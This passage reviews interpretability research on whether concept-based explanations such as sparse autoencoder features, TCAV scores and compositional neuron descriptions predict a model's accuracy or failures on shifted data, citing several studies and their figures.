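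The researchers also tested whether the SAE classifiers failed because they relied on irrelevant concepts. They had a language model rank the eight concepts in each classifier by relevance, then removed the least relevant ones. In two of the three tasks they examined, keeping only the top concept improved the AUC on the changed data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the loss caused by the change. The main problem seems to have been that relevant concepts stopped responding. These results come from eight tasks and old dictionaries, so they do not establish how often newer dictionaries fail, but they do show that a good detection score on familiar data does not guarantee good detection on changed data.

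*Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, by Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues, appears to reach a more reassuring conclusion about skin cancer models. The researchers trained 16 network architectures on each of three collections of skin images, giving 48 models, and used TCAV to test for eight signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. Some signs should raise the score for melanoma and others lower it, so the researchers flipped the TCAV scores where necessary before averaging them. The resulting *concept detection scores* differed little between images from a model's own collection and images from the other two.

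TCAV tests only a concept's effect on the class score, so despite their name, these scores do not measure whether a model detects streaks in an image. Schwinghammer and colleagues could not check detection on the three collections because they have no concept labels. They checked it instead on held-out images from a fourth collection, which had supplied the concept examples. The average $F_1$ there was 0.705, compared with about 0.51 for classifiers trained on random labels.

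The choice of layer may also explain some of the stability. The researchers applied TCAV immediately after the last convolutional layer, and TCAV scores cannot vary between sets of images if only linear layers follow. The closer the later layers are to linear, the less one can infer from the result about changes in the data. The study is therefore evidence that TCAV explanations are stable for these networks, but it does not support counting concepts in images from another hospital.

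### Whether interpretable concepts indicate accuracy

A different approach is to check whether a network tends to be right when the concepts behind its prediction make sense to people. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found early evidence for this in a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. They described each of the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer with a logical combination of labelled concepts, such as "water or river, but not blue". They measured how well each description fitted its neuron, using the same kind of overlap score as NetDissect, and then calculated the network's accuracy on the inputs that activated that neuron.

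The network tended to be more accurate when neurons that were better described by concepts were active, with a correlation of 0.31. This weak correlation accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between neurons. It was also measured across neurons within one dataset, so it does not show that the network would be more accurate on a new dataset where its activations are more interpretable. Neurons that match a label such as "pool table" may be active in scenes that are easy to recognise.

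The relationship reversed in a network that judged whether one sentence implies another. The correlation was −0.60, so the network was less accurate when neurons with good descriptions were active. Many of these neurons followed crude rules. One was active when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it pushed the network toward answering "contradiction". Mu and Andreas explain that any rule simple enough to state with their list of words was too simple for the task. Whether an understandable concept predicts higher or lower accuracy therefore depends on whether it is a sound reason for the answer.

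A concept that is a bad reason for a prediction can still help to predict failures. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE concept that separated human text from AI text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space. A classifier that relied on this concept would probably fail on AI text with the last character removed, which a developer could test by making that change. However, the researchers could also have found the flaw without an SAE, because their ordinary logistic regression also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

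Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar data from a model's internals remains difficult. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures on such data as a significant challenge for current methods. One positive result comes from artificial tasks and does not use concepts. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained many small transformers, the type of network behind language models, until all of them were perfectly accurate on familiar data, but they followed different rules on unfamiliar data. A simple analysis of their attention patterns, which show what parts of the input a model draws on, could reveal which rule a model would follow. Every model had 100% accuracy on every group in the labelled data, so reweighting would have predicted 100% for all of them and could not have told them apart.
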